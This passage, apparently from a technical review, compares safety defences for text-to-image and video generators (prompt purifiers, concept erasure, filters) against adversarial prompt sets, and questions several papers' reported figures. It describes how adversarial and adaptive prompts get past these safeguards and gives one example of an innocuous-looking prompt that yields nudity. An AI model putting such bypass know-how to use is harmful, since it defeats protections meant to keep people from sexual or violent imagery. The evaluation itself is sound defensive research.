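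Real prompts can also be harmful because of how their words combine. Tan and colleagues give the example "a woman, renaissance style, art", which may lead to a nude portrait although none of its words refers to nudity. PurifyGen could easily miss this because it evaluates each embedding separately. SAFREE averages the embeddings, which adds up their separate toxic parts but can't detect harm that arises only when harmless parts are combined. Both methods might still work if the text encoder has already captured the combined meaning in the embeddings, since there could then be a direction to remove, provided the list of phrases covers it.

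### Similar meanings and linear separability

In experiments with Latent Guard, Liu and colleagues ranked whole prompts only by how close their CLIP embeddings were to those of listed concepts. For concepts outside Latent Guard's training set, this gave an AUC of 0.733 when the prompt named the concept but only 0.596 when it used a synonym (0.5 is guessing). With Latent Guard's trained layer, the scores were 0.944 and 0.913.

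The trained layer uses only the encoder's output, so that output must contain the prompt's meaning, but simply measuring closeness to the listed concepts detects it poorly. Other words in the prompt also affect the comparison. On I2P++, closeness scored 0.299, so harmless captions were usually closer to the listed concepts than real users' unsafe prompts were. Comparing individual tokens should reduce this problem, but it doesn't help when no single word shows the harm.

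Liu and colleagues also plotted CLIP's embeddings in two dimensions, and safe and unsafe prompts were thoroughly mixed. Tan and colleagues instead assume "strong linear separability", meaning that a flat boundary can divide safe from unsafe embeddings. This assumption could be correct even though the prompts were mixed in the two-dimensional plot.

The prompts in the plot came in pairs, such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". Suppose the two prompts in each pair differ by 1 unit along a single harmful direction, while different subjects lie 10 units apart along other directions. Each unsafe prompt's nearest neighbour is then the safe prompt in its pair. The plotting method, t-SNE, is designed to keep near neighbours together, so the two prompts land side by side and the plot looks mixed. A flat boundary halfway along the harmful direction would still separate all the safe prompts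 from the unsafe ones.

Safe and unsafe prompts separated clearly in a second plot, which used Latent Guard's trained layer. But Liu and colleagues had given the layer the correct concept for each unsafe prompt and its safe counterpart, and an operator wouldn't know that concept in advance.

Neither plot shows whether CLIP's own embeddings are linearly separable. Tan and colleagues support the claim that they are only by citing the paper that introduced CLIP. Elsewhere they blame the side effects of weight editing on unsafe and harmless concepts being "entangled", which is hard to reconcile with strong separability. A clean split on a small sample would not be convincing unless the boundary also worked on new prompts, because in 768 dimensions a flat boundary can divide almost any 769 points correctly, even if they are labelled at random.

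Some evidence suggests that purification can work on unseen prompts. Park and colleagues' simple classifier recognised most harmful phrases it had not seen before, although it also flagged some harmless ones on related subjects. All the phrases were short, which made them easier to classify than full prompts.

Even perfect separability would not show that removing one direction is enough, because a classifier needs only one distinguishing feature, while a purifier has to remove every feature the generator can use. This also helps explain why LEACE needs only one direction while Park and colleagues' harmful phrases spanned many. LEACE removes the average difference between two groups, but the phrases also differ from one another, and a generator can draw each of them.

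### Harm that spreads to other tokens

Tan and colleagues object that self-attention spreads harmful meaning beyond the token that a purifier alters. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, "killed" has a toxic part of 0.8, and the encoder has passed a fifth of that, 0.16, to each of the other nine, for a total of 2.24. Purifying "killed" perfectly would leave 1.44, so a part of the picture that drew equally on all ten tokens would still receive 64% of the original toxic signal. The real amount of spreading depends on the encoder and the prompt, and cross-attention rarely draws on all tokens equally.

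Harmful meaning may change direction as it spreads between tokens, because self-attention multiplies embeddings by learned matrices and further layers transform the result. Purifying every token may therefore miss meaning that lies along directions the original phrases don't cover. DTVI's text stage alters all tokens, but by itself it prevented only 54% of harmful images on average across three test sets. Its limit on how far an embedding can move probably accounts for some of the shortfall.

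### Concepts missing from the list

If an unlisted concept $h$ is at right angles to every phrase on the list, projection leaves it unchanged:

$$(I-P_C)\,h = h.$$

Purification helps less than one might expect when $h$ lies only partly in the toxic subspace. If $h$ makes an angle of 60 degrees with that subspace, the component inside it is half as long as $h$, but removing that component leaves a vector 87% as long as the original. Park and colleagues found that a subspace built from six kinds of harm captured far less of a seventh kind, which suggests that this limitation matters in practice.

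LEACE has a similar dependence, because it needs examples labelled with the concept. It also equalises averages only for the kind of data it was fitted to, so the averages may differ again when someone deliberately writes unusual prompts.

### What happens to the rest of the prompt

Removing a concept can do little harm if the task hardly depends on it. After LEACE removed gender from the biographies, a classifier still identified the person's profession 77.3% of the time, compared with 79.3% before. Using LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of a language model did much more damage, because the model depended on that information. The prediction error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect.

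Park and colleagues found that harmful concepts can also share directions with useful ones. A prompt about a hospital, for example, may need some of the same directions as one about an injury.

Image purifiers have a related problem. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues that they pull unfamiliar images towards their own training data, so a classifier may misread a clean photo it would otherwise have recognised. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, almost all the damage to clean pages came from purifying the product photos, which the agent needs and the attacker alters, and leaving the rest of the page alone barely reduced it. If the harmful word in a prompt is also its subject, purifying only that word may still damage the picture.

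### Limits on any filter

A filter that sees only the prompt has to make some mistakes, however good it is. The picture also depends on random noise, so the same prompt can produce a harmful image on one run and a harmless one on the next. Suppose a prompt leads to a harmful picture with probability $p$. Refusing it is a mistake with probability $1-p$, and accepting it is a mistake with probability $p$, so the lowest possible error rate is

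$$\min(p,\ 1-p).$$

If a prompt has probability $p = 0.3$ of producing harmful output, a filter can only refuse it, even though the output would be harmless 70% of the time, or accept it and allow harmful output 30% of the time. Purification can instead lower $p$.

Computing power imposes another limit. The *LEACE* paper points out that a model's output can't contain more information about a concept than its input or internal states do. Whatever the prompt contributes to a harmful picture must therefore be present in the embeddings, but finding it may be impractical. In the worst case, the paper notes, the information could be encrypted, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient program could read it without the key. A filter could fail in the same way if the model behind it can decode something the filter can't. This is more of a concern when a powerful language model interprets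 the request than when the generator relies on a small text encoder.

The LEACE team suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as detecting it. They also conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data were generated, no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier and leave everything else intact. They have not proved this, but earlier attempts at nonlinear erasure support it, because methods designed to defeat one family of nonlinear classifiers did not work well against others.

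## Results on unseen prompts

Yoon et al. and Cao et al. both compared edited generators with purifiers on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives each method's ASR, which here counts only nudity, and its CLIP score on harmless COCO captions. The two papers report CLIP scores differently.

| Defence | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score, SAFREE paper | CLIP score, PurifyGen paper |
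|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 98.7% | 83.1% | 95.7% | 69.7% | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| ESD | 14.0% | 75.0% | 52.8% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 30.7 | 29.7 |
| MACE | 2.3% | 14.6% | 7.6% | 18.3% | 17.6% | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| UCE | 10.3% | 66.7% | 33.1% | 86.7% | 43.0% | 31.3 | 30.3 |
| RECE | 6.4% | 38.1% | 13.4% | 67.5% | 65.5% | 30.9 | 29.9 |
| SAFREE, own paper | 3.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% | 58.5% | 28.2% | 31.1 | – |
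| SAFREE, PurifyGen paper | 3.4% | 41.2% | 29.5% | 58.5% | 28.2% | – | 29.1 |
| PurifyGen | 2.8% | 37.7% | 12.6% | 55.3% | 17.4% | – | 30.5 |

MACE, which combines fine-tuning with closed-form editing, was safer than PurifyGen on four of the five sets. The gap was only half a point on I2P but 37 points on MMA-Diffusion, where three times as many prompts got past PurifyGen as got past MACE. PurifyGen was safer on UnlearnDiffAtk, by 0.2 points. Cao and colleagues describe PurifyGen's performance as "on par" with training-based methods, which overstates its result on MMA-Diffusion.

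MACE follows harmless prompts less well than the undefended model. Its CLIP score is 29.4 in both papers, about two points lower, and its TIFA score is also lower.

PurifyGen had a lower ASR than ESD, UCE and RECE on every set. Its ASR was less than one point lower than that of RECE, an edit that takes about three seconds, on P4D and Ring-A-Bell, but 48 points lower on UnlearnDiffAtk.

PurifyGen removed 85% of the successful attacks on Ring-A-Bell but only 42% on MMA-Diffusion. Ring-A-Bell may suit this kind of defence because its prompts lie much closer to SAFREE's nudity subspace than ordinary captions do, as Yoon and colleagues found. PurifyGen and SAFREE both test for that closeness.

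All these prompts use new wording for nudity, which the defenders had set out to remove, so they don't show how the defences handle a harmful concept that nobody put on the list.

### Conflicts between the SAFREE and PurifyGen papers

Every ASR that the two papers share is identical to three decimal places, except for SAFREE's scores on P4D and Ring-A-Bell. Cao and colleagues therefore probably reused the earlier figures instead of repeating the tests. The two exceptions also appear in a row of PurifyGen's ablation, which suggests a mix-up in one of the tables.

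The comparison depends on which figures are used for SAFREE. With those from SAFREE's own paper, SAFREE beats PurifyGen on Ring-A-Bell, and PurifyGen leads by only 0.6 points on I2P, 0.7 on P4D and 3.2 on MMA-Diffusion. Tan and colleagues use a copy of P4D with 151 prompts, so 0.7 points is a single prompt. PurifyGen has a large lead only on UnlearnDiffAtk, where it is ahead by 10.8 points.

PurifyGen's advantage in picture quality is also doubtful. It has the highest CLIP score of any defended model in Cao and colleagues' table, but most of the other methods score about a point lower in that table than in Yoon and colleagues' earlier one, and SAFREE scores two points lower. PurifyGen would score below ESD, UCE, RECE and SAFREE if it were compared with their earlier figures.

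The other two quality measures differ in an even stranger way.

| Defence | FID, SAFREE paper | FID, PurifyGen paper | TIFA, SAFREE paper | TIFA, PurifyGen paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 163.5 | 0.803 | 0.317 |
| MACE | 52.2 | 195.6 | 0.711 | 0.265 |
| UCE | 31.3 | 120.7 | 0.805 | 0.300 |
| RECE | 37.6 | 145.2 | 0.787 | 0.294 |
| SAFREE | 36.4 | 137.4 | 0.790 | 0.291 |
| PurifyGen | – | 134.2 | – | 0.301 |

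Ten defences have an FID in both papers, and each one's later figure is between 3.7 and 3.9 times the earlier one. Their later TIFA scores are all about 0.37 times the earlier ones. Repeating the measurements with different pictures or software would be unlikely to change every method's scores by almost the same factor, so the two sets of figures probably come from the same source. If the FID factor also applies to PurifyGen, its FID on the earlier scale would be about 35, almost the same as SAFREE's.

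### Tests by other researchers

Na and colleagues reran SAFREE, with its official code and default settings, when they tested their own method, STG. On Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, 64% of the pictures were still harmful with SAFREE, compared with 92% without a defence. SAFREE now has three published scores on tests called Ring-A-Bell: 11.4%, 29.5% and 64%.

Na and colleagues attribute the difference from the SAFREE paper's results to their prompts, the official set from Ring-A-Bell's developers, which they describe as more challenging. A harder set would explain worse scores, but the order of the methods also changed. Safe Latent Diffusion left 24% of pictures harmful in Na's test and did far better than SAFREE, whereas its strongest setting left 57% in Yoon and colleagues' test. Na's team gave Safe Latent Diffusion the same list of sexual phrases as SAFREE, which may have helped it.

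The results for artists' styles also changed, with SAFREE losing the clear lead it had in Yoon and colleagues' experiment. After UCE removed Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o still recognised him in 95% of pictures in that experiment but in only 45% in Na and colleagues', the same share as for SAFREE. UCE also preserved other artists' styles better, with 95% recognised against SAFREE's 75%. Each artist had only 20 prompts, so the difference between 95% and 45% for Van Gogh is ten pictures.

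A broader comparison was more favourable to purification. Lee and colleagues tested twelve defences on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with three collections of unsafe prompts, using the same two image classifiers throughout. CoProV2 contains machine-written prompts about 723 harmful concepts, while people wrote the prompts in I2P and Unsafe Diffusion.

| Defence | Harmful images, CoProV2 | Harmful images, I2P | Harmful images, Unsafe Diffusion | CLIP score on COCO |
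|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 36% | 52% | 33.4 |
| UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% | 31.8 |
| ESD-u | 22% | 25% | 21% | 27.2 |
| SAFREE | 9% | 9% | 11% | 32.0 |
| Latent Guard | 6% | 16% | 10% | 33.3 |
| GuardT2I | 7% | 9% | 11% | 33.2 |
| Prompt projection | 4% | 6% | 4% | 33.4 |

SAFREE produced far fewer harmful images than either UCE or ESD and followed harmless captions slightly better. Lee and colleagues were promoting their own method, prompt projection, but they had no obvious reason to favour SAFREE over UCE or ESD, so their comparison is better evidence for purification than those by SAFREE's developers.

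GuardT2I, a trained prompt filter, was about as safe as SAFREE, but it refused 32.87% of the harmless COCO captions. Latent Guard refused 13.53%. Both filters' CLIP scores look good partly because they exclude the captions each filter refused.

Lee and colleagues used ordinary unsafe prompts for this comparison. They tested only their own method on adversarial prompts, so the table doesn't show whether SAFREE would keep its lead on those.

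### PromptSan's count of exposed body parts

Xie and colleagues tested PromptSan by running the nudity detector NudeNet on images generated from the I2P prompts and counting every exposed body part, so one image can count several times. NudeNet also detects armpits, bellies and feet, which many people would not call nudity.

| Defence | All detections | Without armpits, bellies and feet |
|---|---|---|
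| None | 659 | 364 |
| UCE | 371 | 191 |
| ESD-u | 79 | 25 |
| MACE | 77 | 21 |
| PromptSan-Modify | 43 | 25 |
| PromptSan-Suffix | 38 | 13 |

Both versions of PromptSan beat MACE comfortably when all detected body parts are counted. But almost half of the undefended model's detections were armpits, bellies and feet. Without these, MACE does slightly better than PromptSan-Modify but still worse than the suffix version.

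That lead depends on how many tokens are adjusted at a time when training the suffix, and Xie and colleagues compared the options on I2P itself. Adjusting the ten most influential tokens gave 38 detections, while adjusting three, five or all twenty gave 136, 99 and 81, all worse than MACE's 77. PromptSan-Modify also did best at the setting they chose, with 43 detections against 70 to 92 at the others. If they picked the settings because of these results, I2P was no longer entirely unseen for PromptSan, and its score on a new set of prompts would probably be worse.

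The UCE figure can vary widely between implementations. Xie and colleagues trained their own version from the public code and counted 371 detections, while Gong and colleagues had counted 186 on the same prompts. Both teams found about 650 without a defence.

Surprisingly, MACE had the best FID (13.4) of the six methods that Xie and colleagues compared, but one of the worst in Yoon and colleagues' comparison. Xie's team compared the pictures with real photographs, while Yoon's compared them with the undefended model's output. MACE's pictures may therefore look realistic but differ greatly from what Stable Diffusion would have drawn. Xie's team also found a low CLIP score for MACE (29.4), so all three papers show that it follows captions less closely.

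### DTVI and negative scores

Tan and colleagues compared DTVI with five other defences on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including SafeGen, which edits the self-attention layers that handle only image features. They report the DSR, where a higher score is safer.

| Defence | I2P, sexual prompts | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | −12.33% | 31.25% | 5.62% | 7.14% | 7.92% |
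| UCE | 8.00% | 40.00% | 16.25% | −4.35% | 14.98% |
| SafeGen | −37.64% | 37.04% | 78.85% | 29.82% | 27.02% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (strongest setting) | 84.51% | 87.50% | 43.12% | 52.25% | 66.85% |
| SafeRedir | 79.07% | 96.15% | 88.34% | 93.04% | 89.15% |
| DTVI | 94.74% | 98.75% | 97.50% | 86.73% | 94.43% |

DTVI left about half as many harmful images as SafeRedir on average, but SafeRedir did better on P4D. On Ring-A-Bell's violence prompts, which are not included in the average, DTVI scored 62.44%, Safe Latent Diffusion 50.00%, UCE 16.24% and ESD 1.52%. These scores cannot be compared with the Ring-A-Bell results for SAFREE and PurifyGen, because those concern nudity.

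DTVI also did best across the seven categories of I2P, with an average DSR of 88.56%. Safe Latent Diffusion averaged 76.46%, UCE 21.26% and ESD 5.74%. Lee and colleagues' I2P figures imply a similar reduction for UCE, 17%, so UCE looks weak against a broad range of harms in two separate experiments.

Tan and colleagues checked by hand whether their automatic judge, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had caused the negative scores. Among the cases that produced those scores, they judged the defended model's image unsafe in 45 of 68 for ESD, 12 of 20 for UCE and 20 of 36 for SafeGen.

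Tan and colleagues conclude that the negative scores are real. The inspection does show that an edit can make the result of a particular prompt worse. But the DSR depends on the balance between images that got worse and images that got better, and they report manually checking only those that got worse. The automatic judge was also wrong about 47 of the 124 images inspected (38%), which is a lot when the score depends on a small difference.

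Chance could explain some of the negative scores too. There were 200 prompts in each I2P category, and a DSR of −12.33% is what ESD would get if harmful images rose from 73 to 82. Suppose an edit left the overall risk unchanged but produced a different picture for every prompt. If the outcomes were independent, the standard deviation of the change in the count would be

$$\sqrt{2 \times 200 \times 0.365 \times 0.635} \approx 9.6.$$

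A rise of nine would therefore be unremarkable. SafeGen's −37.64% is much harder to explain this way.

Tan and colleagues instead blame the entanglement of harmful and harmless concepts. They suggest that suppressing one concept can push its neighbours towards harmful content, but did not test this directly. Edited models also did worse than the original in Yoon and colleagues' experiments. On UnlearnDiffAtk, ESD raised the ASR from 69.7% to 76.1% and Concept Ablation raised it to 86.6%, giving DSRs of −9% and −24%. That prompt set comes from research on erased models, so it may be especially effective against them.

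ESD's results on I2P vary enormously between papers.

| Experiment | What the score counts | Change with ESD |
|---|---|---|
| PromptSan | Exposed body parts | −88% |
| Prompt projection | Inappropriate images of any kind | −31% |
| SAFREE | Images with nudity | −21% |
| DTVI | Sexual images | +12% |

The experiments with the two largest reductions used ESD-u, the version suited to nudity. Tan and colleagues had ESD erase seven concepts at once, which is harder than erasing nudity alone. Their result is fair evidence about ESD as a general-purpose defence, but it is little evidence of how well ESD removes a single concept.

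### Whole-prompt and token-level purification

Tan and colleagues argue against altering only selected tokens. DTVI's ablation allows a partial check of this argument because it tests the text and visual stages separately. SafeRedir is a useful comparison because it alters only selected tokens.

| Defence | DSR, I2P sexual prompts | DSR, MMA-Diffusion | DSR, P4D | Change to harmless pictures (LPIPS) |
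|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTVI, text stage only | 80.00% | 55.62% | 26.96% | 0.40 |
| DTVI, visual stage only | 73.97% | 90.00% | 68.75% | 0.26 |
| DTVI, both stages | 94.74% | 97.50% | 86.73% | 0.43 |
| SafeRedir | 79.07% | 88.34% | 93.04% | 0.10 |

DTVI's text stage, which alters every token, was about as good as SafeRedir on ordinary sexual prompts but far worse on both adversarial sets. It also changed harmless pictures four times as much as SafeRedir did. The visual stage provided most of DTVI's protection against adversarial prompts.

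The text stage still contributed. On P4D, 73% of the harm remained with the text stage alone, 31% with the visual stage alone, and 13% with both. The combined result is better than the 23% expected if the two stages acted independently.

These results undercut Tan and colleagues' conclusion that working on the whole prompt is more robust than working on tokens. Tan and colleagues suggest that SafeRedir did better on P4D because those prompts favour methods that explicitly redirect the meaning, but they did not test this. The results don't refute the idea that meaning spreads across the prompt, because the two methods differ in other ways. SafeRedir also uses the developing image, and it lacks the tight limit on how far DTVI's text stage can change a prompt.

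That limit seems to matter. As Tan and colleagues relaxed it, DTVI's DSR, apparently on P4D, rose from 68.42% to 92.92%, almost matching SafeRedir's. The FID between defended and undefended pictures also rose, from 15.37 to 27.68, compared with 4.43 for SafeRedir. A fairer test would apply the same correction, with the same limit, once to every token and once only to the tokens flagged as harmful.

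SAFREE is missing from the comparison, although Tan and colleagues discuss it as a leading token-level method. SAFREE's own results convert to a DSR of 81% on I2P, 39% on MMA-Diffusion and 61% on P4D. The complete DTVI scored higher on all three, while its text stage alone beat SAFREE on only one. But the experiments used different judges and slightly different generators, so these figures can't replace a direct test.

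### How the image judge affects the score

The judge is the program, or occasionally the person, that decides whether an image is harmful. Two tests of undefended Stable Diffusion on I2P judged harm differently. Yoon and colleagues counted only nudity and found harmful images for 17.8% of prompts. Lee and colleagues scored each image with both NudeNet and Q16, a classifier for inappropriate content in general, and used the higher score. They found harmful images for 36% of prompts.

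Researchers can ask language models much vaguer questions. To check for violence, Na and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether an image might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or "might otherwise cause anxiety", so a harmless picture of a spider could count as a failure.

They also scored the same experiments with Q16, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.943 across methods and settings. This supports the ranking of the methods but not the percentages, because two judges' scores would correlate perfectly even if one always found twice as many harmful images as the other.

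Judging errors matter most when the true rate is low. On I2P, the ASRs of MACE, PurifyGen and SAFREE lie between 2.3% and 3.4%. If 3% of a model's images were harmful, and the judge flagged all of them plus 2% of the harmless ones, the measured rate would be 4.9%. Another defence could appear safer only because fewer of its harmless images were wrongly flagged.

### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

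Researchers usually take adversarial prompts from public collections and run the same ones against every defence. Tan and colleagues did this with MMA-Diffusion, P4D and Ring-A-Bell. Fixed sets make a comparison repeatable, but they measure how well old attacks still work against a new defence.

An adaptive attacker looks for prompts that work against the defence in use. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate prompts and the defence stops 99% of them. The ASR on a fixed test would be 1%. But an attacker who can see the results has ten prompts that work, and can reuse them or look for similar ones. The ASR of the prompts they use next could be close to 100%.

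A fixed set of prompts can also make a fragile defence look strong. If a prompt works only because it produces a very particular embedding, almost any change to that embedding may stop it, even one that removes no harmful meaning. A low ASR would then reflect the prompt's fragility more than the purifier's effectiveness. RECE, for example, looked robust against one common attack but not against Lu and colleagues' stronger search.

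Some purifier tests go a little further by including attacks. Na and colleagues added STG, SAFREE and other purifiers to a fine-tuned generator, then used an attack designed to recover erased concepts from the weights. STG helped most, but the attack targeted the fine-tuned model, not the purifier. When Lee and colleagues applied four attack methods to CoProV2, the share of harmful images with prompt projection rose only from 4% to between 5% and 6%. They list online attacks, in which the attacker keeps responding to the defence, as future work.

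These tests also assume that the purifier stays on. Zheng and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee this once the code and weights are public.

### The missing comparison with word blacklists

None of the tables above includes a word blacklist. The filters in Lee and colleagues' comparison are trained. Latent Guard compares a blacklist with other filters, but not with edited generators or purifiers.

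Two studies cover part of the gap. *MacPrompt* (2026) reports adversarial prompts that got past a blacklist every time and succeeded against several concept-removal defences. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (2026) examines prompts that become harmful by combining several concepts. It covers ten generators, checkers for finished images, and concept-erasure methods including ESD, UCE and RECE, but not keyword blacklists or token-level purifiers.

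Comparing all three defences in one table would require a common measure. Researchers often score a filter by the share of prompts it lets through, and an edited generator or purifier by the share of prompts that yield a harmful image. A blacklist that refused nothing would let through 100% of both I2P and P4D, but its ASR measured by nudity in the resulting images would be 17.8% on I2P and 98.7% on P4D. A fair test would count harmful images for every defence and record how many harmless prompts each one refused or visibly changed.

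## Moving a defence to another generator

Most published tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, both from 2022. An operator who switches to a newer generator can keep a word blacklist as it is, because the list depends only on the prompt's text. Most other defences depend on the generator's text encoder or weights, so the operator has to rebuild part of them.

### What a new generator requires

| Defence | What the operator can keep | What the operator must do for the new model |
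|---|---|---|
| Word blacklist | The whole list | Nothing |
| Separate text classifier | The whole classifier | Nothing |
| Concept erasure | The names of the concepts | Repeat the training or edit, and sometimes change the method |
| SAFREE and PurifyGen | The lists of phrases | Encode the phrases again and perhaps adjust the thresholds |
| Classifier that reads the generator's embeddings | The training prompts | Train it again |
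| Steering directions inside the denoising network | The pairs of prompts | Run the new generator on them and record its features |

Even a blacklist may need new entries if the new model understands more languages. Alibaba's test prompts for recent generators are in English and Chinese, and an English-only blacklist would miss the Chinese prompts.

A list of phrases is easier to move than a trained classifier because the new encoder can process the phrases again. Suppose the new encoder arranged its embeddings exactly like the old one but along different axes, so that an orthogonal matrix $Q$ turned every old embedding $p$ into $Qp$. The phrase matrix $C$ would become $QC$, with the projection

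$$P_{QC} = QC\,(C^{\top}Q^{\top}QC)^{-1}C^{\top}Q^{\top} = Q\,P_C\,Q^{\top}.$$

It follows that $(I-P_{QC})\,Qp = Q\,(I-P_C)\,p$, so purification would give the same result as before, expressed along the new axes, but the old classifier would fail. For example, if $Q$ swapped the first two coordinates, "killed" would change from $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ to $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. A defence that still removed the old toxic direction, $(1,0,0)$, would take out the harmless 0.6 and leave the toxic 0.8.

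Real encoders differ in more than their axes. CLIP gives Stable Diffusion 1.4 up to 77 embeddings of 768 numbers each. T5 gives FLUX, a newer generator, up to 256 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, so a classifier built for CLIP couldn't accept T5's output. T5 may also place the listed phrases differently relative to other words, and encoding the list again can't correct that.

Retraining a classifier can work well. For *InGuard*, Alibaba's researchers trained a small prompt classifier for each of five generators. These classifiers identified the level of sexual content correctly for 93.0% to 93.8% of prompts and raised false alarms on 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless ones. A separate classifier that could serve all five generators unchanged was correct for 90.7% of prompts and raised false alarms on 8.0% of harmless ones. InGuard's check during generation takes more work to move because it must be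 trained on pictures from the new generator. Making 50,000 of these pictures would take one graphics card between 69 and 391 hours at the speeds Alibaba measured.

A defence inside the text encoder can move to any generator that shares the encoder. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) edits only the first block of the CLIP text encoder and transfers the edited encoder to FLUX without further training. But FLUX also encodes the prompt with T5, which the edit doesn't change, and Qwen-Image has no CLIP encoder to replace.

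### SAFREE on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3

Yoon and colleagues describe SAFREE as "architecture agnostic" and test it on two later versions of Stable Diffusion. SDXL is a larger model that uses the older, convolutional type of denoising network. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer and three text encoders (two versions of CLIP, and T5). The table gives the ASR without and with SAFREE, followed by the DSR.

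| Test set | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | 98.7% → 38.4% (61%) | 70.9% → 28.5% (60%) | 71.5% → 27.1% (62%) |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% → 11.4% (86%) | 53.2% → 24.1% (55%) | 64.6% → 43.0% (33%) |
| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% → 58.5% (39%) | 50.1% → 16.9% (66%) | 52.8% → 16.5% (69%) |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% → 28.2% (60%) | 34.5% → 24.6% (29%) | 59.8% → 30.2% (49%) |

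The average DSR fell from 61% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 52% on SDXL and 53% on Stable Diffusion 3. The paper's text gives 48% and 47% for the newer models, slightly less than its table implies. SAFREE hardly affected how well harmless pictures matched their prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3, for example, the TIFA score fell from 0.884 to 0.872.

The averages don't show large changes on individual attacks. SAFREE was equally effective against P4D with all three generators, but its DSR on Ring-A-Bell fell from 86% to 33%. On MMA-Diffusion it rose from 39% to 69%, which may be due more to the prompts than to SAFREE. The prompts' developers tuned them against older models, and without any defence the prompts worked only about half as often on the new ones. Prompts that only just work on a new model may also be easier to disrupt.

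### Video models

The SAFREE and PurifyGen teams also tested their purifiers on two video generators, ZeroScope (a convolutional network) and CogVideoX-5B (a transformer). PurifyGen's claim to generalise to other model architectures rests only on these tests. The SAFREE team used 296 prompts in five categories from SafeSora, a video-generation prompt collection, and had GPT-4o judge 16 frames from each video.

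| Unsafe videos | ZeroScope | With SAFREE | With PurifyGen | CogVideoX-5B | With SAFREE | With PurifyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 51.51% | 18.18% | 13.26% | 75.75% | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Animal abuse | 66.66% | 37.03% | 35.14% | 92.59% | 48.14% | 44.27% |
| Terrorism | 76.00% | 52.00% | 50.09% | 76.00% | 56.00% | 54.00% |
| Violence | 71.68% | 50.60% | 48.61% | 80.12% | 59.03% | 49.23% |
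| Racism | 73.33% | 57.77% | 53.47% | 73.33% | 64.44% | 63.24% |

PurifyGen reduced sexual content on ZeroScope by 74% but violence by only 32%. On both models, both purifiers were most effective against sexual content and least effective against racism.

Neither paper explains the pattern, but the role of individual words may partly explain it. Nudity often depends on one or two words, and without them the scene still makes sense with clothed people. One of the terrorism prompts describes a group planning a nuclear attack on a city. If a defence weakens only "terrorists" or only "attack", the prompt still describes either an attack or terrorists with a bomb. Racism can depend even more on who is doing what to whom. The lists probably matter too. Park and colleagues found that a typical category of harmful phrases spreads over about 22 directions, so a few phrases about violence would miss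 most of those directions.

Some of these differences amount to only a few videos. The SAFREE paper's percentages all correspond to whole numbers of videos if the categories, in the table's order, contain 33, 27, 25, 166 and 45 prompts, a total of 296. On CogVideoX, SAFREE therefore reduced the number of racist videos from 33 to 29.

With these counts, none of PurifyGen's ten percentages gives a whole number of videos. For example, 13.26% of 33 videos would be 4.4 videos. Cao and colleagues may have used different prompts, but their figures for the undefended models are identical to the earlier ones. They could also have averaged several runs, but 50.09% would require at least 23 runs of 25 prompts. PurifyGen's small lead over SAFREE is therefore doubtful.

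SAFREE reduced sexual videos on CogVideoX from 25 of 33 to 10. This is reasonable evidence that the mechanism still works on a new model, since such a drop would be unlikely if the listed phrases had lost their connection to the content. But an operator who needs reliable protection would probably not accept ten explicit videos from 33 requests.

A stricter test is whether the defence works as well on the new model as on the old one. SAFREE passes this test on P4D and fails it on Ring-A-Bell. Neither paper allows a comparison for violence and racism, because their safety tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 counted only nudity. The weak results there could come from the move to video or from the categories themselves. SAFREE isn't limited to nudity, since it worked well across hundreds of harmful concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the tests that accompany prompt projection.

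### Generators with T5 or language-model encoders

Many newer generators replace CLIP with T5 or a full language model. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EraseAnything++*, argue that T5 suits whole sentences better than single words. They compared its embedding of "nude" with those of more than 30,000 vocabulary entries, and the three closest were "lean", "deer" and "girl". A defence that measures closeness to listed words may therefore work poorly with T5. But they tested a single word, while a purifier uses embeddings from a complete prompt and can combine several phrases.

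*InGuard* provides a more direct test. It compares SAFREE with SAGE, its own purification step, on five recent generators with language-model encoders, covering pornography, gore and five cartoon characters. Both methods processed the same prompts, which InGuard's classifier had flagged as risky. "Made safe" is the share of unsafe pictures that became safe, and "disturbed" is the share of harmless pictures that no longer matched their prompts.

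| Generator | Text encoder | Made safe, SAFREE | Made safe, SAGE | Disturbed, SAFREE | Disturbed, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [klein] | Qwen3-8B | 58.2% | 67.6% | 10.0% | 4.9% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3-4B | 49.2% | 67.0% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.7% | 55.9% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| InternVL-U | InternVL3.5 | 29.2% | 54.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and ByT5 | 21.4% | 29.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |

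SAFREE still reduced the number of unsafe pictures on every generator, but by less than half on four of the five. SAGE did better on all five, though its developers ran the comparison and chose separate sensitivity settings for each generator.

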